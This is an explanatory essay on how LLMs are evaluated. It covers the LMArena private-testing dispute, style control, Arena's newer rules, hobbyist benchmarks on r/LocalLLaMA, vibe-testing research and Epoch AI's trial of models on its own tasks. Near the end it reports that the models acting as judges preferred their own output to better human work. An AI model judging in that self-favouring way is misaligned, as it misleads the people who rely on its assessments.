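LMArena, now called Arena, disputed the paper point by point. Its best objection concerned the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues had simulated this gain by drawing ratings at random around 1200, and LMArena said they had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The paper's own figures support this. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The first would need a standard deviation of roughly 65 points and the second one of 27, so the simulation cannot show how large the gain was on the real site.

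LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 tested models, with 3,000 votes each, gains about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating's standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models should score a little over two standard deviations above its true rating, or about 14 points. LMArena was also right about the shrinkage, because if the old votes stay in the rating, doubling the total halves the gain.

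Yet this addresses only the part of the problem due to luck. LMArena added that any larger gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is good. Llama 4 fits that argument poorly, because Meta found a version that voters much preferred and then released a different one. Even when a developer releases the version it chose, the high rating shows that the model suits LMArena's voters, and more votes will not reveal whether it is better at anything else.

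LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, and the researchers would agree, but they argued that a developer can benefit from this kind of noise by keeping the higher score.

LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, but Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had tested none before it began to investigate the practice. LMArena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In the same reply, it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the old version had not made this clear and that small laboratories may not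 have known they could ask.

The dispute over open models' share is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the true one was 40.9%. The paper now puts fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and open-weight models, such as Llama, at another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not deny that it showed some models more often than others, but said it favoured the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

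The last disagreement was about what developers can do with the data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from LMArena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with an older Llama. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" improvement in the paper's abstract. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the answers, and that a fixed set of prompts differs from the live site. Both points are fair, so the figure does not show what would happen to a real rating. The experiment does suggest that LMArena data helps mainly with prompts like those on the site, because both copies trained on it scored slightly lower on MMLU than the copy trained without it.

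Willison was disappointed that an earlier LMArena response left out the scores that developers never publish. He wanted a footnote beside each top model showing how many variants its developer had tried and how the others had scored.

### What voters reward

Critics also object to the voters' taste. Mowshowitz read Maverick's winning answers and found them "absurdly obnoxious and bad". A reader of the newsletter listed their common features, including praise for the question, thousand-word replies to simple questions and scattered emojis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison used every day and Zuckerberg called great, ranked around 20th on LMArena. Surge AI makes the same criticism, but it sells human evaluation and so stands to gain if developers stop trusting free votes.

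LMArena had anticipated part of this criticism. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, introduced style control, which adds an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items to the rating calculation. If two models are equally good but voters prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, the ordinary method would rate the wordier model about 70 points higher. Style control estimates from all the contests how much voters favor extra length, and removes that advantage from the ratings.

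With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. If voters had liked only its length and formatting, it would probably have fallen much closer to the released version's 32nd place. It may have had other merits, or voters may have enjoyed its flattery and jokes, which style control's four features do not measure. Style control can also overcorrect, because some long answers win by being more complete.

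Style control also doesn't change what people ask. Singh and colleagues note that LMArena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, perhaps 2,000 words, and that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Instead of relying on such votes, people can test models themselves. Andrej Karpathy, who in 2023 had called Chatbot Arena one of two evaluations worth trusting, suggested after the paper came out that people also look at OpenRouter, a service that ranks models by how much its customers use them. Those customers have reason to choose well because they have work to do, though Willison warned that one very large customer could distort the ranking.

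### The rules since 2025

LMArena kept several of its promises. In the mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it told all developers that they could test several variants, and from 15 June 2025 it listed retired models publicly on its site. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that LMArena had almost stopped showing, when its official list of retired models had only 47.

The site became Arena in January 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its rules as of late October. A developer that wants a public score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version, a rule that would have caught Llama 4. The April version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers to choose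 the system message for a public model, which could make it behave differently from a plain download. Arena had dropped the sentence allowing this by October.

Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them, and only they receive the results. Arena marks the released variant's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which corrects for a variant that did well in testing by luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, so a reader in late 2026 still cannot tell whether a top model was its developer's only entry or the best of 27 variants.

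Arena has kept correcting its method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from contests inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, and it adjusted the ratings for both biases. In June it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. This leaderboard relies on signs such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt.

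It has also become a large business. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company's paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena needs readers to believe its rankings, but it now also sells evaluation in the industry whose products it ranks.

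## The members' own tests and vibe checks

Members of r/LocalLLaMA who trust neither a developer's scores nor LMArena's votes can test a model themselves. Some ask it a few questions and post their impressions. Others run hundreds of questions several times, compare quantized copies of one model, or give a model a task they already need done.

### How members respond to a test

Lee and colleagues studied what happened after someone posted a useful but incomplete model, tool or test. Commenters soon pointed out what was missing. When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members suggested that the tasks might have been cherry-picked, and others described their own prompts that the model had failed. Posters whose results were criticized usually ran new tests or released an improved model.

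Some commenters repeated posters' tests. One reran a computer science benchmark on Qwen2.5 14B with the poster's method but different software, and reported 268 right answers out of 410. Another doubted a result and was sure there was a bug "in your benchmark, or in the loader, or in the quantization code".

However, members rarely reran each other's tests. In the threads on how members solve problems, Lee and colleagues counted 101 comments that shared a personal experience and only 4 that added data to someone else's test.

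A few tests become lasting projects. Examples in the study's posts include a remake of the UGI-Leaderboard on Hugging Face and a benchmark for writing database queries. A long discussion of how to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering led a member to build AutoRAG, a toolkit that helps standardise such tests.

A member can also keep a set of questions private so that no developer can train on them. This is easier with a model run at home, because a paid service receives every question it answers. But if the questions are private, nobody else can check them or the marking.

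### Ravenwolf's exams and repeated runs

Wolfram Ravenwolf, a German AI engineer, became known on the forum for long comparisons of models for chat and role-play. He turned the exam from his regular mandatory data-protection training at work into a test of more serious use. *LLM "serious use" comparison*, a draft note from Woohyeuk Lee's research for the study of the forum, calls the method very narrow. Ravenwolf used the material and questions from that one course, and had each model play a character he had written.

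The exam had advantages over a vibe check because someone else had set the questions and decided the right answers. But it covered only one subject, and each model also had to role-play, which could interfere with its answers.

For *The Great LLM Showdown* (2024), Ravenwolf asked 21 models one question in German, three times each. The instructions were in English and told the model to reply in the user's language. Google's Gemma 2 27B replied in English every time, and he rated it unusable.

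He then found that Gemma 2 wrote excellent German if the user asked for it directly. The model had no separate system message, so it had treated the long English instructions and the short German question as one message, in which the English outweighed the German. Ravenwolf stood by his ratings. He had a point, because he wanted an assistant that would follow those instructions, but the rating was wrong as a judgment of Gemma's German.

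His later work was much more systematic. In *LLM Comparison/Test* (2024), he tested 25 models on the computer science part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. He did 59 runs of 410 questions, which took more than 70 hours, and published the result of every run. He thought that with more subjects or runs, the models would have been out of date before he finished.

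The repetition soon proved useful. In four runs at 8 bits per weight, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview got 324, 314, 308 and 305 questions right. The first two runs used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them. This should make a model faster without changing the quality of its answers, yet at first it seemed to have raised the score from 75% to 79%. When a second run with the same settings reached only 76.6%, Ravenwolf put the difference down to "statistical variance". He was probably right. Both runs with the technique beat both runs without it, but that would happen by chance one time in six if the technique made no difference to the scores.

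A dull setting turned out to matter more. QwQ reasons at length before it answers, and the benchmark software cut its replies off at about 2,000 tokens. Ravenwolf raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, or 8,192 for the 3-bit copy. Averaging his runs gives these scores:

| Bits per weight | Default limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| 4.25 | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| 3.0 | 65.1% | 68.7% |

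The 4.25-bit copy with the longer limit beat the 8-bit copy with the default limit. A member who compared those two runs without noticing the different limits would have concluded that quantization improved the model. The 3-bit copy did far worse than either, but was the only one of the three that would fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

Ravenwolf also compared some of his results with the benchmark makers' own. His second run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched their 82.44% exactly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 80.7% in his runs and 71.22% in theirs. A gap that large on 410 questions is very unlikely to be chance, so either the setup or the model behind Google's service had probably changed.

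In his January 2025 update, Ravenwolf compared DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, which had both averaged 77.93%. They gave different answers to 101 of the 410 questions. Each got about 90 wrong, but they had only 45 of those in common, so each solved about 45 questions that the other missed. Someone whose work resembled one of those groups of questions would find one model much better than the other. Ravenwolf advised readers to try any model on their own tasks, whatever its score.

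### The 4-bit copy that beat the 8-bit copy

Members who download a quantized model want to know how much quality they lose. *Benchmarking effects of quantization*, another of Lee's draft notes, summarises a post that tried to measure this for Llama 3. The full-precision model was significantly better than any quantized copy, and quality dropped sharply below 4 bits. Surprisingly, the 4-bit copy beat the copies at 5, 6 and 8 bits.

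This is hard to believe as a general rule. An 8-bit copy's weights are closer to the originals than a 4-bit copy's, so the 8-bit copy should behave more like the full-precision model, which did best. Cruder rounding might happen to help on a few questions, but chance or a fault in the setup is a more likely explanation.

Ravenwolf's runs of QwQ show how easily chance could reverse the ranking of two copies of a model. On the default limit, the 4.25-bit copy got 308, 304, 296 and 294 questions right in four runs, about three percentage points fewer on average than the 8-bit copy. If he had run each copy only once, he might have got 308 for the 4.25-bit copy and 305 for the 8-bit copy. That is the only one of the 16 possible pairings of runs that puts the 4.25-bit copy ahead, and one other gives a tie.

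The poster asked whether the pattern would hold for the larger Llama 3 70B, and whether someone could write a script to automate the test. According to Lee's drafts, commenters wrote scripts that automated the comparison and checked whether the differences were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance if the copies were equally good. Lee and colleagues also describe members pooling results for 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit copies so that no one had to do all the testing.

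These scripts were more useful than the surprising result, because other members could run them on other models. But they account only for random variation, so if a software bug harmed the 8-bit copy every time, more runs would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### How people vibe-test

Most vibe checks involve no script. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers from social media sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. Asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

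The volunteers were not typical users. Nearly all used AI every day, only 6% had no technical background, and people who like testing models had more reason to take part. The 86% figure also shows only that impressions and scores often disagree, and either could be wrong.

The researchers then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to pick out the individual tests, then checked the results by hand. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had chosen those two models by vibe-testing. They concluded that people tailor the questions they ask and the standards they use to judge the answers.

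Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this tailoring changes which model wins, using AI models in place of users on programming problems. They sampled 100 problems from each of two benchmarks and wrote four personas, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A model rewrote each problem as each persona might ask it, and AI judges compared two models' answers from that persona's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges chose a winner based on qualities such as clarity and tone. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

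On one of the benchmarks, MBPP+, the first model in each pair won this share of comparisons:

| Models | Persona | Original | Neutral rewording | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | Beginner | 48% | 44% | 93% |
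| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | Beginner | 54% | 54% | 54% |

GPT-5.1 often answered the original problems with a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote long answers like a tutor's. The judges thought the long answers were better for a beginner. When the question sounded like a beginner's, GPT-5.1 did much better. A beginner who chose between the two models by reading their answers to benchmark questions might therefore pick the wrong one. The two Qwen models show that the effect is not universal.

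The weak point is the judging. Six graduate students compared some of the same answers and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. But the sample included only eight comparisons with personalised prompts. Agreement on those was low, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The jump from 3% to 77% depends on the personalised prompts, so people might not share the judges' preference.

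The design raises other doubts. GPT-5.1 rewrote many of the prompts and was one of the judges of its own answers. The results were mostly similar when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts, which makes the rewriting less of a concern but not the self-judging. Personalising a prompt also changed its length and the style of answer it requested, so the experiment cannot show how much each change mattered. Every task was a single programming question with no follow-up.

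### How much a small test can show

Suppose a member gives two models an 18-question exam, and one gets 16 right and the other 14. Their scores are 0.89 and 0.78, a gap of 0.11. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a gap from its true value, is

√(0.89 × 0.11/18 + 0.78 × 0.22/18) ≈ 0.12

The gap is smaller than its standard error, so the exam is only weak evidence that the first model is better. If each model still answered the same proportion of questions correctly, the member would need about 90 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors.

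This calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A fairer comparison counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to the winner, there were two such questions and the winner got both right. Even then, if the models were equally good, one of them would win both questions by chance half the time.

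A small exam can reveal a large difference between models. If one model can answer 90% of such questions and another 60%, the weaker one has about a 2% chance of matching or beating the stronger one on 18 questions.

The best defence of a personal test is that it only has to help its owner choose a model, so it doesn't need to suit anyone else. If two models are too close for 18 questions to separate, the owner usually loses little by choosing the worse one. This defence fails when the owner posts a ranking of 20 models and other people choose from it, because their tasks are different and the order may be due to luck.

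Asking more questions would not remove a tester's bias. LMArena's votes are blind, but someone testing models at home usually knows which one is answering. Having just spent a weekend installing a model, or having read that it is a fraud, may change how they grade its answers. A short script can prevent this by removing the models' names and shuffling the answers before the tester reads them. Shuffling also guards against favoring the answer on the left, a bias that LMArena had to correct.

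Expectations can also come from the forum. The Lurk Report's *Local LLMs are ready for real work. The trust model is not*, a newsletter issue from about May 2026, describes a member who gave up on local models for coding after comparing them with the hosted tools at work. One commenter reported a similar experience and blamed the forum for "unrealistic expectations". Another complained that the poster had left out the hardware, the settings and the software around the model. Without those details, readers could not tell whether the model was bad at coding or the setup was faulty. Ravenwolf had confused the same two problems when judging Gemma.

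A large number of reports can correct for one person's bad setup or odd taste, which is why the forum's comments can be worth reading. But members read one another before they post. If *n* reports are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent reports:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

One hundred reports with a correlation of 0.1 between them carry about as much information as nine independent reports. Nobody has measured the correlation on r/LocalLLaMA, but people who download the same faulty copy of a model, or repeat the first confident comment, will raise it. A member who tries a model before opening the thread adds more information than one who tries it afterwards.

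### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has run a more careful version of what members do when they try a model on their own jobs. It began in February 2026, when one employee, Anson Ho, tested AI on tasks from Ho's own job and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial that October, in which Epoch judged models by the standards it applies to its staff. The trial used six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

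In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but when staff graded the work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

Hong and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to the fact that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, whereas Epoch's tasks require a model to find the relevant context and use tools. In the November trial, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason for caution about AI judges like those of Itzhak and colleagues.

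The 17-point gap is good evidence about Epoch's work but weaker evidence about anyone else's. If the November trial had 11 tasks, as the first one did, the gap equals full marks on about two of them. A few tasks that happened to suit Fable could account for much of it, and a company that needs different work from a model might find the order reversed.
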